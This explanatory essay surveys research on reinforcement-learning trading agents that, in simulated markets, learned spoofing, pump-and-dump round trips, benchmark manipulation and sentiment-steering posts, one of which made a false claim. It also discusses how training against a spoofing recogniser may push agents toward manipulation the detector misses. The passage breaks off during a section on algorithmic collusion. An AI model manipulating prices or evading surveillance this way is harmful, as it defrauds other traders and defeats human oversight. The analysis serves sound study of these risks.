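# Why market surveillance can miss manipulation learned by trading agents

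## Market manipulation, surveillance alerts and learning agents

Market manipulation distorts the price of a financial instrument or misleads other traders about its supply or demand. Exchanges, brokers and regulators look for it mostly with software that flags suspicious orders and trades for a person to review. That software draws heavily on schemes that regulators have already uncovered. Some trading programs learn by trial and error to increase their profits, instead of following trading rules written by a programmer. In simulated markets, some of these programs have learned to move prices to their own advantage.

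### How orders and trades move a price

More than half of the world's financial markets use a limit order book, according to *Queue Imbalance as a One-Tick-Ahead Price Predictor in a Limit Order Book* (2015). The book is the list of unexecuted buy and sell orders for a security, ranked by price. A limit order specifies whether its owner wants to buy or sell, the quantity, and the worst price the owner will accept. If nobody will trade at that price, the order stays in the book, and its owner can cancel it at any time before it executes. A market order trades immediately at the best prices available in the book.

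Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, drew a small example. Here it is with one large order left out for the moment:

| Side | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | 101.12 | 4 |
| Sell | 101.10 | 15 |
| Sell | 101.04 | 20 |
| Sell | 101.03 | 8 |
| Buy | 101.01 | 3 |
| Buy | 100.99 | 11 |
| Buy | 100.98 | 18 |

The bid is the highest price any buyer offers, here 101.01, and the ask is the lowest price any seller will take, here 101.03. The spread is the gap between them, 0.02, and the midprice is the halfway point, 101.02. What people normally call "the price" is a value between the bid and the ask (*Order flow and price formation*, 2021), so anything that shifts the bid or the ask shifts the price, even without a trade.

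Suppose a trader sends a market order to buy 28 shares. It uses up the 8 shares offered at 101.03 and the 20 at 101.04. The lowest remaining offer is now 101.10, and the midprice has risen from 101.02 to 101.055. Economists call this price change market impact. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) divides it into a temporary part, which only worsens the price the trader gets, and a permanent part, which stays in the market price afterwards. The paper also cites many measurements in which the impact of single trades is concave: an order twice as large moves the price by less than twice as much. Because of this concavity, a trader may be able to expect a profit from buying shares and then selling them all, purely through the effect of those trades on the price.

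An order can also move the price without trading. Returning the missing order to the book adds a bid for 200 shares at 101.00, one cent below the best bid. The best bid, the ask and the midprice don't change, but buyers now appear to want 232 shares instead of 32, against 47 on offer. A trader who reads the book for clues sees demand at about five times supply, expects the price to rise and bids higher. These bids from other traders then push the price up.

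Wang and colleagues quote the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, as saying that many traders weigh the relative number of bids and offers in the order book before they trade. The researchers simulated a market with two kinds of ordinary trader. Some ignored the book, and others used recent orders to estimate how likely an order at each price was to trade. The book readers made prices more informative and left traders as a whole better off, so in a range of market conditions reading the book was the better strategy. But it also exposed the market to manipulation by anyone willing to post false orders. When the researchers added a manipulator and let the traders choose their strategies again, fewer of them read the book, but some still did, and the market stayed open to manipulation. The manipulator in this model followed a script the researchers had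 written and did not learn.

### What the law counts as manipulation

That bid for 200 shares is proper if its owner wants to buy 200 shares at 101.00, but it is a false signal if the owner plans to withdraw it before anyone can sell to them. The two orders look identical in the book. A cancellation is only weak evidence of a false signal, since traders often cancel orders they placed in good faith.

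Under US law, whether trading is manipulative usually depends on intent. Section 9(a) of the Securities Exchange Act bans a series of transactions that raises or depresses a security's price "for the purpose of inducing the purchase or sale" of that security by others. For futures and similar contracts, the statute quoted in *Deterring Disruption in the Derivatives Markets* describes spoofing as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer ...". In May 2013 guidance, the CFTC interpreted this as requiring more than recklessness. Cancelling an order in good faith is not spoofing, but even a single order can be spoofing if the trader placed it intending to cancel it before execution.

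Some provisions of the same statute don't require intent. Buying at a price above the lowest available offer is an offence regardless of the trader's intent, although the CFTC said it did not plan to pursue purely accidental one-off trades. Disorderly trading in the closing period, when the exchange sets the day's settlement price, is an offence if the trader was at least reckless.

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014), also covers conduct based on its likely effect. Article 12, in the consolidated version from the European Union (2024), covers any order, trade or other behaviour that gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. It also covers behaviour that secures a price at an "abnormal or artificial level". Traders have a defence if they establish both a legitimate reason and conformity with a market practice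 that the authorities accept. A later paragraph extends the article to cancelled and modified orders and explicitly names algorithmic strategies. Knowledge still matters in some cases, such as spreading false information through the media, which is covered only if the person knew or ought to have known that it was false.

The difference matters when a program learns its own way of trading. If the program discovers that a large bid makes other traders pay more, a US spoofing case still requires a person who intended to cancel that bid, and there may be no such person. Tsaknaki and colleagues cite earlier warnings that rules designed around human intent are hard to apply to autonomous traders. Under the broader European definition, the misleading signal can be enough without that intent, but someone still has to notice it.

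Compliance staff search for manipulation using typologies, which are named patterns with recognised signs. Regulators publish lists of these typologies, and three come up repeatedly in work on learning agents.

Spoofing means placing orders one intends to cancel, to mislead others about supply or demand. Wang and colleagues reproduce an alleged example from a 2013 notice by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The trader placed large sell orders that pushed the price down, bought, then replaced the sell orders with large buy orders and sold at the higher price. The sequence took 0.6 seconds.

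In a pump and dump, someone raises the price of an asset and then sells at the higher price. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) defines it by the use of false or exaggerated claims to raise the price, but buying the asset can also raise the price. Tsaknaki and colleagues use the term for a strategy that consists only of purchases and sales.

Benchmark manipulation is trading to move a reference price that determines the payout on the trader's other holdings. A trader might lose 50 dollars by forcing a closing price up one cent and gain 1,000 dollars on contracts that settle against that price. The trades at the close, viewed alone, seem merely unprofitable.

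### From an order record to a case

The owner of the 200-share bid might sell a few shares at the improved price and cancel the bid half a second later. In the EU, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/957* (2016) requires trading venues, and firms that professionally arrange or execute trades, to monitor all of their orders and transactions. It counts each modification or cancellation as an order too. The venue would therefore have separate entries for the bid's arrival and withdrawal, and it would need software that can replay the order book around them.

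Those entries pass through a detector, which is a rule or trained model that checks trading records for suspected abuse. A simple hypothetical rule might flag any account that posts an order ten times the usual size, trades on the opposite side and cancels the large order within a second. Our trader matches this rule, so the detector raises an alert, which means the record needs review, not that abuse has been found. The regulation calls for systems that produce alerts "in line with predefined parameters", so somebody has to choose what to look for before the trading happens.

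Next an analyst looks at the alert, because the regulation requires human analysis by trained staff. The alert often has an innocent explanation. For example, news may have broken in that half second and led the trader to change course. If the analyst forms a reasonable suspicion, the firm must send the regulator a suspicious transaction and order report (STOR) without delay. Firms are not supposed to forward every alert. When they decide against a report, they keep the analysis for five years and can use it to refine the detector. A regulator that receives a STOR may ask for more data, open an investigation and sometimes bring a case.

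FINRA's *Technology* page gives a peak of 600 billion transactions in a day, which the US broker regulator runs through hundreds of surveillance algorithms and patterns. In Britain, the FCA received 3,806 suspicious transaction and order reports (STORs) in 2025. Only 679 concerned market manipulation, and nearly all the rest concerned insider dealing. The figures come from different countries, so their ratio would be meaningless, but people clearly review only a small fraction of the trading record, and that fraction depends on what the detector flags.

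This makes a missing alert different from a wrong decision later on. An analyst who dismisses an alert leaves a written reason that a colleague can revisit, but if no alert fires, there is usually nothing to revisit. Sometimes alerts are missing because of ordinary technical faults. The FCA's *Market Watch 79*, a bulletin for firms, describes faulty set-ups, bugs and missing data that left whole segments of a firm's business unmonitored, or let an alert fire for only some of the conduct it was meant to catch. A firm can repair such faults once it finds them. It is harder to see what to repair when the detector works as its builders intended but they did not anticipate the conduct.

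### Measuring what a detector misses

Imagine 10,000 episodes of trading for which the truth is somehow known. All the counts here are invented.

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| **Abuse** | 60 true positives | 40 false negatives |
| **Legitimate trading** | 240 false positives | 9,660 true negatives |

A false negative is a case of abuse for which the detector raises no alert, and a false positive is an alert on legitimate trading. Recall is the share of all real cases that the detector flags:

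$$\text{recall} = \frac{60}{60 + 40} = 60\%$$

In this example, 240 of the 300 alerts are false positives that waste the analyst's time. Firms hesitate to loosen their rules because doing so would normally produce more false positives, even though it would also raise recall. Overall accuracy, the share of episodes that the detector sorts correctly, is a poor guide when abuse is rare. The detector here is 97.2% accurate, but one that never raised an alert would be 99% accurate with a recall of zero.

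Recall is also hard to measure, because calculating it requires the number of real cases, which nobody knows in a live market. *AIMM-X* (Neela, 2026) describes a monitoring tool that uses publicly accessible signals to look for periods in which returns, volatility and public attention all depart from their usual levels. The tool flagged 233 such periods across 24 securities in 2024. Neela presents them as triage for human investigators and accepts that nobody can say definitively which ones contain manipulation, so the tool has no recall figure. Exchanges have far richer data, but they too can count misses only among the cases that somebody eventually recognised.

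If 50 of the 9,660 "true negatives" in the table were really manipulation of a kind that no one has yet identified, there would be 150 real cases, and true recall would be 60 out of 150, or 40%. The firm would still report 60%, even if the unfamiliar cases doubled, because its figure measures performance only on familiar abuse.

### How a policy comes to contain conduct nobody specified

Reinforcement learning is training in which an agent (here, a trading program) tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards actions that earn more. At each step $t$ the agent observes a state, which might consist of its cash, its shares, the time left and the best few prices in the book. It then takes an action, such as buying five shares, posting a bid at 101.00 or cancelling one. The market moves, and the agent receives a reward $r_t$, for example the change in the value of its account.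 The rule it has learned for choosing an action in each situation is its policy, written $\pi$. In the simplest version, training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward over the $T$ steps of an episode:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

A value-based learning method estimates how much each action will eventually earn and favours the action with the highest estimate, while a policy-gradient method adjusts the probabilities of the actions directly. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026) compares one method of each kind. The traders in the study have no hand-coded rules. Each type of trader is given an objective, and the agent must discover a policy that maximises it.

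Posting a large bid earns nothing immediately, but because the formula sums rewards over time, training credits earlier actions with rewards that arrive later. Early in training, an agent acts more or less at random, so it occasionally posts a large bid, sells a few shares to traders who have raised their own bids, and then cancels. It ends that episode with slightly more money than in most others, so training makes both the large bid and the cancellation a little more likely next time. Over many thousands of episodes, the agent can learn to repeat the sequence routinely, without anyone programming it to and without needing a concept of deceit.

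Designers specify a set of permitted actions and a reward, which leaves many possible trading strategies open. The agent that Tsaknaki and colleagues trained had 21 steps, and at each one it could buy or sell up to 15 units. Counting only whole units, that gives more than 10<sup>31</sup> possible sequences, before applying the requirement that the agent finish with no holdings. A reward based on profit ranks these sequences only by how much money they make, so a dollar earned by predicting the price counts the same as a dollar earned by pushing it. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of gap between what the reward measures and what the designer wanted "reward misspecification".

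An agent can learn to manipulate a market only if prices respond to it during training. A program that learns only from a recording of past prices cannot discover its own influence, because nothing it does changes the recording. Both routes described earlier have appeared in simulated markets that do respond. Tsaknaki and colleagues made their agent start and end with no position, so that any expected profit had to come from its effect on the price. At intermediate volatility it found profitable round trips without being told how prices react to trades. At high volatility it failed, as did the conventional method they compared it with. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) summarises an experiment showing the route through displayed orders, in which a trader with simple profit as its goal took up spoofing in a market simulator called ABIDES, so long as it could place and cancel limit orders. The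 people who build a simulator choose how its prices and other traders react, so these results show that profit-seeking training can produce manipulation but are weak evidence of how often it does so on real exchanges.

Both of those agents learned behaviour that already has a name, and a detector built for spoofing might well catch an agent that spoofs. But an agent rewarded only for profit has no reason to prefer schemes that compliance staff would recognise. If it distorts a price in a way that no regulator has yet prosecuted, will surveillance raise an alert? If not, what kind of test would find the distortion?

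## How an agent rewarded for profit learns to move prices

In simulated markets, trading agents have learned to spoof, to pump and dump, and to manipulate a benchmark. These experiments differ in how much of the scheme the researchers supplied. An agent given a "spoof" action only has to learn when to use it, whereas an agent that can only buy, sell or wait has to work out how to combine those actions into a scheme. An experiment shows discovery only to the extent that the agent found something the researchers had not supplied.

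### From ready-made schemes to plain buying and selling

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) describes a simulated trader whose market, possible actions and rewards were specified in advance. The market is a small grid in which each cell represents a level of growth in a portfolio of two futures contracts. The trader moves between cells by buying or selling a contract, and an obstacle in one cell represents a contract that too few people are willing to trade. The trader can buy honestly, sell honestly or do nothing. It can also choose manipulative versions of each purchase and sale, which move the obstacle out of the way. It loses one point for moving to another cell and gains one for reaching the target.

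From one cell, spoofing reaches the target in two moves and the honest route takes four, so the best policy there is to spoof. The researchers calculated this policy using value iteration, which needs no trial and error because it works from a complete description of the market's rules. Those rules already included the effect of spoofing. The researchers acknowledge that manipulation might not be optimal in a more complex grid.

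So this model provides little evidence about whether a learner would find spoofing, but it does show how incentives affect whether spoofing is optimal. When Martínez-Miranda and colleagues raised the cost of each manipulative action from 1 to 4.53, as if a regulator had imposed fines, spoofing dropped out of the best policy. Making spoofing unreliable was less effective, since it remained optimal in some cells even when it worked only 10% of the time. They found much the same for pinging, in which a high-speed trader posts orders inside the spread and cancels them almost at once to detect hidden buyers or sellers.

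Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, supplied the trading program with far less. At each of 800 turns, the program could buy one share, sell one share or wait. Mizuta used a genetic algorithm instead of reinforcement learning. It started with 10,000 random lists of 800 moves, ran each in a simulated market and ranked them by profit. The best 400 survived unchanged, and splices of them replaced most of the others, with some random changes. After 1,500 generations, or 15 million simulated markets, Mizuta examined the most profitable list.

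The program began by buying heavily, which pushed the price up. The price then kept rising for a while with little further buying, and the program sold its shares for more than it had paid. This is a pump and dump, which nobody had described to the program.

The price kept rising because almost all of the other 900 traders followed trends, and an early burst of buying led them to buy too. Each of them formed an expectation from the gap between the price and a fixed fundamental value, the recent change in price, and random noise. The recent change usually mattered most because Mizuta drew its weight from a range of 0 to 100, and the other two weights from a range of 0 to 1. A market with fewer trend followers might not have rewarded the same scheme.

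The other traders also drew the same random numbers in every run, so the algorithm had 15 million attempts at one fixed sequence of market events. It produced a list of moves fitted to that sequence rather than a policy that could respond to new situations. Mizuta ran the whole search only once and argues that one case is enough to show that such discovery is possible. That seems right, but we can't tell from one case how easily other programs would find the scheme.

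### Losing on trades to gain on a benchmark

Mizuta's program profited on the shares it traded, whereas a benchmark manipulator accepts losses on its trades for the sake of its other holdings. Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman (2019), in *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*, built a market to study this. Ten background traders and one manipulator traded a single security. The benchmark was the average price of all their trades, weighted by volume. The manipulator could own at most 10 units of the security, but it also had an outside holding equivalent to 40 units of the benchmark:

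$$\text{total result} = \text{trading result} + 40 \times \text{benchmark}$$

With a holding of +40, the manipulator could lose 3 points on each of ten trades, raise the benchmark by one point, and still finish 10 points ahead. In half of the set-ups the holding was −40, so the manipulator gained when the benchmark fell.

In this version, Shearer and colleagues wrote the manipulator's strategy themselves. The manipulator shifted its bids and offers in the direction that helped its outside holding, by a fixed amount of 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000, in a market where the security was worth about 100,000. They then looked for equilibria, which are combinations of strategies in which no trader could do better by changing only its own strategy. In every market they tried, they found an equilibrium in which the manipulator chose a shift of 2,500.

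In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, Shearer and Rauterberg (2022) added strategies learned through deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network represents the policy. Again, the manipulator did worse in the market but more than made up for it on the benchmark. In the 2019 model, the background traders as a group gained too, because the manipulator was in effect subsidising their trades. The losers were outside parties with the opposite interest in the benchmark, who had placed no orders in the market. A surveillance team that relies on complaints from other traders might therefore not learn of the manipulation for a long time.

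The designers built the incentive to move the benchmark into the reward, so the agent had to learn only how to move it cheaply, not that doing so was worthwhile. A firm could create the same incentive unintentionally by rewarding an agent on the value of a whole portfolio that includes benchmark-linked contracts.

### Assembling a spoof from ordinary commands

In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) gave an agent commands that many trading programs would need. It could buy at the available price, post a bid slightly below the current price, refresh that bid, cancel its open orders, sell its holding or do nothing. The reward was the profit or loss on each completed position, less a small charge for every message to the exchange. The simulated market also included ten high-frequency traders that predicted short-term price moves from the balance of bids and offers in the order book.

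The agent used Q-learning, with a table that stored an estimated value for each action in each situation. Byrd trained each agent for ten simulated days and tested it for ten more. A restricted version that could not post passive bids or cancel orders earned an average of 405 dollars a day. With all commands available, the agent earned between 23,644 and 120,997 dollars a day, depending on the bid size Byrd allowed. Most of the money came from the high-frequency traders who read the order book.

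Byrd concluded that the agent had learned to spoof, although nobody had rewarded it for spoofing or shown it an example. The conclusion was based partly on where the agent's profits came from and partly on the high scores a separately trained recogniser gave its order sequences.

But the set-up made the discovery easier. Before training, Byrd wrote a spoofing strategy using the same commands and checked that it made money, so a profitable spoof was known to be possible. Byrd also chose the size of the bids and included a signal for when the market had moved away from the agent's open order. With seven yes-or-no conditions and six commands, the agent had only 768 values to estimate at most. It still had to learn the right sequence and timing of commands.

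In *From Single to Multi-Agent AI Traders*, a student project that Byrd supervised, Warlick (2024) replaced the table of estimates with a neural network that could read continuous market data. This agent also learned to spoof, but it often learned to profit without spoofing. Warlick's explanation is that the network was better at inferring hidden patterns in the market, such as the market maker's habits. On this evidence, a more capable learner doesn't necessarily spoof more, since it may also be better at finding legitimate ways to profit.

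### Training against a recogniser

To discourage the behaviour, Byrd then trained a neural network on 2.6 million sequences of 20 order actions, about 3.2% of them generated by hand-written spoofers and the rest by honest traders. The network gave any sequence a score $\Theta$ between 0 and 1. On test sequences from the same simulation, it missed one of about 17,000 spoofing examples.

Byrd used this score in two ways. One was to shrink the reward $r$ for a profitable trade when the recent actions resembled spoofing:

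$$r' = r \times (1 - \Theta)$$

If the score was 0.9, for example, a profit of 100 dollars counted as only 10. The other way, action reranking, applied before the agent acted. The recogniser scored the sequence each possible command would produce, and the agent became less likely to choose commands that looked like part of a spoof. The results below are daily averages in dollars. The last column covers the traders who read the order book, except the one with the fastest connection.

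| Experimental trader | Recogniser's mean score | Trader's profit | Result per book reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, honest | 0.000 | 517 | −1,654 |
| Learner with restricted commands | 0.000 | 405 | −1,776 |
| Hand-written spoofer | 0.842 | 48,627 | −158,853 |
| Learner with all commands | 0.755 | 61,764 | −756,587 |
| Same, with reduced rewards | 0.072 | 19,987 | −86,130 |
| Same, with reranked actions | 0.043 | 21,871 | −83,964 |

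Byrd reads the last two rows as agents that earned good profits without learning to spoof. That may be correct, but it assumes the recogniser catches every form of spoofing. With reranking, the agent's score fell by 94%, but it kept 35% of the profit, and the book readers still lost about 50 times as much as they did to the honest hand-written trader. Some of this could be legitimate income from passive bids, which neither honest trader posted. Training could also have produced the same figures by steering the agent towards sequences that still misled the book readers but no longer resembled Byrd's hand-written spoofers.

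The experiment can't be used to distinguish between these explanations, because the same recogniser both deters manipulation and measures success. Byrd acknowledges that the guidance "can only inhibit behavior that it recognizes". Training probably also makes the problem worse. Once the score affects the reward, any profitable sequence that the recogniser misses earns a higher reward than an equally profitable one that it catches, so the agent shifts towards sequences that the recogniser misses.

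The recogniser also examines one trader's orders at a time. Warlick points out that a firm's agents could share information and trade through several connections to the exchange. A check would then have to cover every combination of connections the agents might be using together, and there are soon too many combinations to check.

### A round trip that profits from price impact

Mizuta's program needed trend followers and Byrd's agent needed traders who read the book. Tsaknaki and colleagues dispensed with other traders and let the price respond to the agent's orders by a formula. Let $v_t$ be the number of units the agent buys at step $t$, with a negative number for a sale. The market price $S_t$ and the price $\tilde S_t$ at which the agent trades are

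$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \theta\,\mathrm{sign}(v_t)\,|v_t|^{\delta} + \sigma \xi_t, \qquad \tilde S_t = S_{t-1} + \kappa v_t$$

The term with $\theta$ is the permanent impact and the term with $\kappa$ is the temporary impact. The $\xi_t$ are random shocks with an average of zero, and the volatility $\sigma$ sets their size. An exponent $\delta$ below 1 makes the permanent impact concave. With the researchers' value of 0.1, doubling an order increases its lasting effect on the price by only about 7%.

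They take their definition of manipulation from a 2004 paper by Huberman and Stanzl. A dynamic arbitrage exists if some sequence of trades over $T$ steps satisfies

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}[X_T] > 0, \qquad\text{where } X_T = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t \tilde S_t$$

Here $X_T$ is the cash left at the end, so the trader expects to gain money despite starting and finishing with no holdings.

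A gain is possible because small orders move the price almost as much as large ones. Buying in many small orders raises the price a lot in total, while selling in a few large orders lowers it only a little, so the trader can sell most of the holding near the top. Tsaknaki and colleagues work this out for a strategy with two trading speeds. The trader buys $\alpha$ units at each of the first $n$ steps, then sells everything in equal amounts over the remaining $m = T-n$ steps. The expected gain is

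$$\mathbb{E}[X_T] = A(n)\,\alpha^{1+\delta} - B(n)\,\alpha^{2}$$

with

$$A(n) = \frac{\theta n}{2}\left[n + 1 - (m-1)\left(\frac{n}{m}\right)^{\delta}\right], \qquad B(n) = \frac{\kappa\, n\, T}{m}$$

The $A$ term is the gain from the lasting changes in price and the $B$ term is the cost of temporary impact. As long as $A$ is positive, the gain outweighs the cost for small trades, and the cost outweighs the gain for large ones. The best speed lies in between:

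$$\alpha^* = \left(\frac{(1+\delta)\,A(n)}{2B(n)}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\delta}}$$

There is no similar formula for the best $n$, so one has to try each value. With $T=21$, $\delta=0.1$, $\theta=0.0001$ and $\kappa=0.0003$, the best choice is 18 buying steps and 3 selling steps, although 17 and 4 would do almost as well. The calculation for 18 is:

$$A = \frac{18 \times 0.0001}{2}\left[19 - 2 \times 6^{0.1}\right] \approx 0.0149, \qquad B = \frac{0.0003 \times 18 \times 21}{3} = 0.0378$$

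$$\alpha^* \approx \left(\frac{1.1 \times 0.0149}{2 \times 0.0378}\right)^{1/0.9} \approx 0.184, \qquad \mathbb{E}[X_T] \approx 0.00104$$

Applying the price formulas to the trades shows where the profit comes from. The calculation leaves out random shocks and states prices relative to the starting price.

| | Buying | Selling |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 18 | 3 |
| Units per step | 0.184 | 1.101 |
| Lasting price change per step | +0.000084 | −0.000101 |
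| Total lasting price change | +0.00152 | −0.00030 |
| Average price of the agent's trades | +0.00077 | +0.00109 |

Each sale is six times as large as each purchase but moves the price only about 20% more. The trader buys 3.30 units and sells them for about 0.000315 more per unit than it paid, which gives the gain of 0.00104. The market price finishes 0.0012 above where it started, although the trader no longer owns anything.

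Concavity is essential to this. If $\delta$ were 1, so that permanent impact was proportional to the size of the order, the expected gain would reduce to

$$\alpha^2\,\frac{nT}{T-n}\left(\frac{\theta}{2} - \kappa\right)$$

With these values of $\theta$ and $\kappa$ that is negative, whatever speed the trader chooses.

### How well the agent did

The learning agent didn't have these formulas. It observed only its holdings, the time and the price, and trained for 500 episodes with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a method in which one neural network chooses the trade and another estimates the eventual reward. Tsaknaki and colleagues compared it with the two-speed strategy and with a strategy from a numerical optimiser that could vary every trade, both of which had full information about the market. They also ran the optimiser with the correct form of the model but with parameters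 estimated from 500 or 5,000 simulated executions.

The researchers tested every strategy in 1,000 new simulations at each of three levels of volatility. The table gives the average gain in ten-thousandths. For most rows, the figure in brackets is the p-value, the chance of seeing an average at least that far from zero if the true expected gain were zero. For the two rows with estimated parameters, they repeated the whole procedure 100 times, and the percentage is the share of repetitions with an average significantly different from zero.

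| Strategy | $\sigma = 0.0020$ | $\sigma = 0.0030$ | $\sigma = 0.0168$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two speeds, full information | 13 (0.010) | 14 (0.070) | 32 (0.480) |
| Optimiser, full information | 23 (0.020) | 25 (0.110) | 48 (0.580) |
| Optimiser, 500 executions | −1,071 (54%) | −2,562 (34%) | −5,942 (46%) |
| Optimiser, 5,000 executions | 13 (36%) | 1 (5%) | −4,082 (33%) |
| Learning agent, 500 episodes | 5 (0.001) | 5 (0.010) | 11 (0.400) |

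The strongest result comes from comparing the agent and the optimiser on equal amounts of data. At low and intermediate volatility, the agent made a small profit after 500 episodes, while the optimiser lost heavily after 500 executions because it acted on bad estimates. With ten times the data, the optimiser earned more than the agent at low volatility and less at intermediate volatility. The researchers describe its intermediate result as a significant profit, but the profit differed significantly from zero in only 5% of the repetitions, which is about what chance alone would produce. They also did not repeat the agent's training 100 times, so the table shows how much the optimiser's results vary by chance but not how much the agent's do.

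At intermediate volatility, the optimiser with full information had an average gain five times the agent's, but only the agent's gain was statistically significant at the 5% level. This is partly because the agent's results varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.0077 against the optimiser's 0.0501. Results vary when a trader holds units while the price moves at random, so smaller holdings give steadier results. If a trader using the 18-step strategy cut every order to 29% of its size, the standard deviation would fall to 0.0077 and the expected gain to about 0.0005, both matching the agent's. The agent's low p-value is good evidence that its gain was real, but not that it traded better than the strategies with full information.

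At the highest volatility, 0.0168, none of the strategies produced a significant profit. The agent's standard deviation rose almost exactly in proportion to volatility, which suggests that it had learned to hold about as much as it did at lower volatility and that noise hid the gain. Detecting a gain of 0.0005 at this volatility would take about 30,000 test runs instead of 1,000. This setting is also the most realistic of the three, because the researchers derived it from the volatility of Microsoft shares in April 2018. The other two levels are 5.6 and 8.4 times lower.

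### Did the agent discover the manipulation?

By the end of training, the agent bought at each of the first 20 steps and sold everything at the last. This looks like a pump and dump that it worked out from profit alone, but the set-up accounts for much of it. The final sale was compulsory, because the agent had to finish with no holdings. The stated reward also favours buying:

$$r_t = S_t v_t - \kappa v_t^2$$

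A purchase costs money, so its cash flow is $-S_t v_t$ before temporary impact. With a plus sign, the reward adds the price of everything the agent buys. Tsaknaki and colleagues derive that the reward at a single step is highest at $v_t = S_t/2\kappa$, which is always a purchase. When they reversed the sign of the first term, the agent learned to sell first instead.

That reversed version matches the cash from a trade, but it has a similar bias because it rewards each sale immediately and counts the repurchase only at the end. In this model, a round trip that starts with selling has the same expected gain as its mirror image. An agent pushed in either direction and then forced to close its position could therefore end up with a profitable manipulation without having found the asymmetry between small and large orders that produces the profit.

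The reward determined the direction of the agent's trades but not their size, and the rules forced the sale at the end. The agent did learn something useful about how much to trade. If it had pursued only the immediate reward, it would have bought the maximum of 15 units at every step, and selling 300 units at the end would have brought an expected loss of about 28. Instead, it became less aggressive during training and ended with a small gain.

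The price also moved at random apart from the agent's own impact, so any strategy with a positive expected gain had to be manipulative. This makes the result easy to interpret but leaves open whether the agent would choose manipulation over a legitimate alternative. Byrd's agent had a legitimate alternative and still spoofed, so that experiment is better evidence on this point. A more convincing test of the round trip would reward the agent with its actual cash gain at the end, let it choose when to close the position, and train many agents from different random starts.

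### An agent that can post as well as trade

An agent may also be able to influence a price without placing an order. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd trained an agent that chose two numbers about every 30 seconds. One determined how many shares to buy or sell. The other, between −1 and 1, set the tone of a social media post about the stock, and a small language model then wrote the post. Another trader read a sample of recent posts, classified them as positive, neutral or negative, and traded in the direction of the prevailing mood.

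The agent's reward was the percentage change in the value of its portfolio, and it had no information about what the second number did. Byrd replayed Nasdaq orders for nine securities, running 180 trials with the agent's posts switched off and 180 with them on. With posts, the agent's average daily profit rose from $533 to $803, with increases for seven of the nine securities. Byrd concludes that the agent learned to use its posts to steer the other trader.

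The figures give only modest support for that. The trader who read the posts lost about 20 dollars a day instead of 17, far too little to account for the agent's additional 270 dollars. The rest could have come from the replayed orders, if that trader's trades moved prices in the agent's favour, or from chance. For most of the securities, profits had a standard deviation between 1,300 and 2,700 dollars. If the trials were independent, the 270-dollar difference is only about 1.4 standard errors, and chance would produce a difference that large fairly often. Byrd also tested the agents on the same hour of data they had trained on, and the trader who read the posts could not learn to ignore them.

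Even so, the design shows how a false claim could arise even though no component was built to make one. The trading agent, which had a financial interest in the price, only set a number, and the language model, which had no position in the stock, wrote the posts. One post described the sale of 10,000 shares within minutes, which had not happened.

### Conditions for learning to move prices

During training, all of these agents could move the prices they traded at. Mizuta repeated the search with prices that did not respond to the program's trades, as in an ordinary test on historical data. With the best list of moves, the program then bought shares because they were below their fundamental value, and the pump and dump disappeared. That protection may end if the agent keeps learning in a live market. How strongly prices respond also matters. When Byrd's agent could post bids of only 750 shares,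 it earned about a fifth of what it earned with bids of 1,500.

Each agent could also hold a position that gained from the price change, such as shares it had already bought or a contract tied to a benchmark. Without such a position, pushing the price only costs the agent money. The position may be outside the market where the agent trades, so a designer who looks only at the reward for individual trades could overlook it.

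Finally, the agent has to try the profitable sequence often enough for training to reinforce it. Byrd's agent needed only ten simulated days because it had few situations and commands to explore, while Mizuta's program had 800 free choices and took 15 million runs. Noise makes the search harder because random price changes can hide a small gain from manipulation. In *Deep Learning to Trade*, Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025) found that other learning agents add to this noise. The investors in their simulated market learned to allow for their own price impact and broadly matched the best possible policy, but they fell short of it when many of them traded together, because each agent's experiments disturbed the prices from which the others were learning. This disturbance might also make a manipulative scheme harder for an agent to learn in a market where many others are learning.

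## How separate learning agents come to earn collusive profits

When agents learning in the same market sell similar products or trade on similar information, each earns more if all of them compete less hard. In many experiments, agents have ended up doing this without making an agreement or exchanging messages. Economists call this algorithmic collusion. The early evidence comes from simulated sellers, whose incentives are easier to follow than those of traders.

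### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

Much of this research builds on a 2020 experiment by Calvano and three other economists. Two simulated firms sold similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. In each period, each firm picked one of 15 prices, and customers bought one of the products or nothing. Competition in this market leads to a price of about 1.47, at which neither firm gains by changing its price alone. If the two firms acted as a monopoly, they would charge about 1.92.

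A Q-learning agent set each firm's price, knowing only the two prices from the period before. Like Byrd's spoofing agent, it kept a table of estimated values, written $Q(s,a)$ for action $a$ in situation $s$. After every period it updated one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit just earned, $s'$ is the new situation, $\alpha$ is the weight on new experience and $\delta$ is the weight on future profit. The last term adds to an action's estimate the profit the agent expects to follow from it. The agents chose prices at random at first and gradually shifted to the price with the highest estimate.

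To measure the outcome, Calvano and colleagues compared the average profit $\bar\pi$ with the competitive profit $\pi^N$ and the monopoly profit $\pi^M$:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

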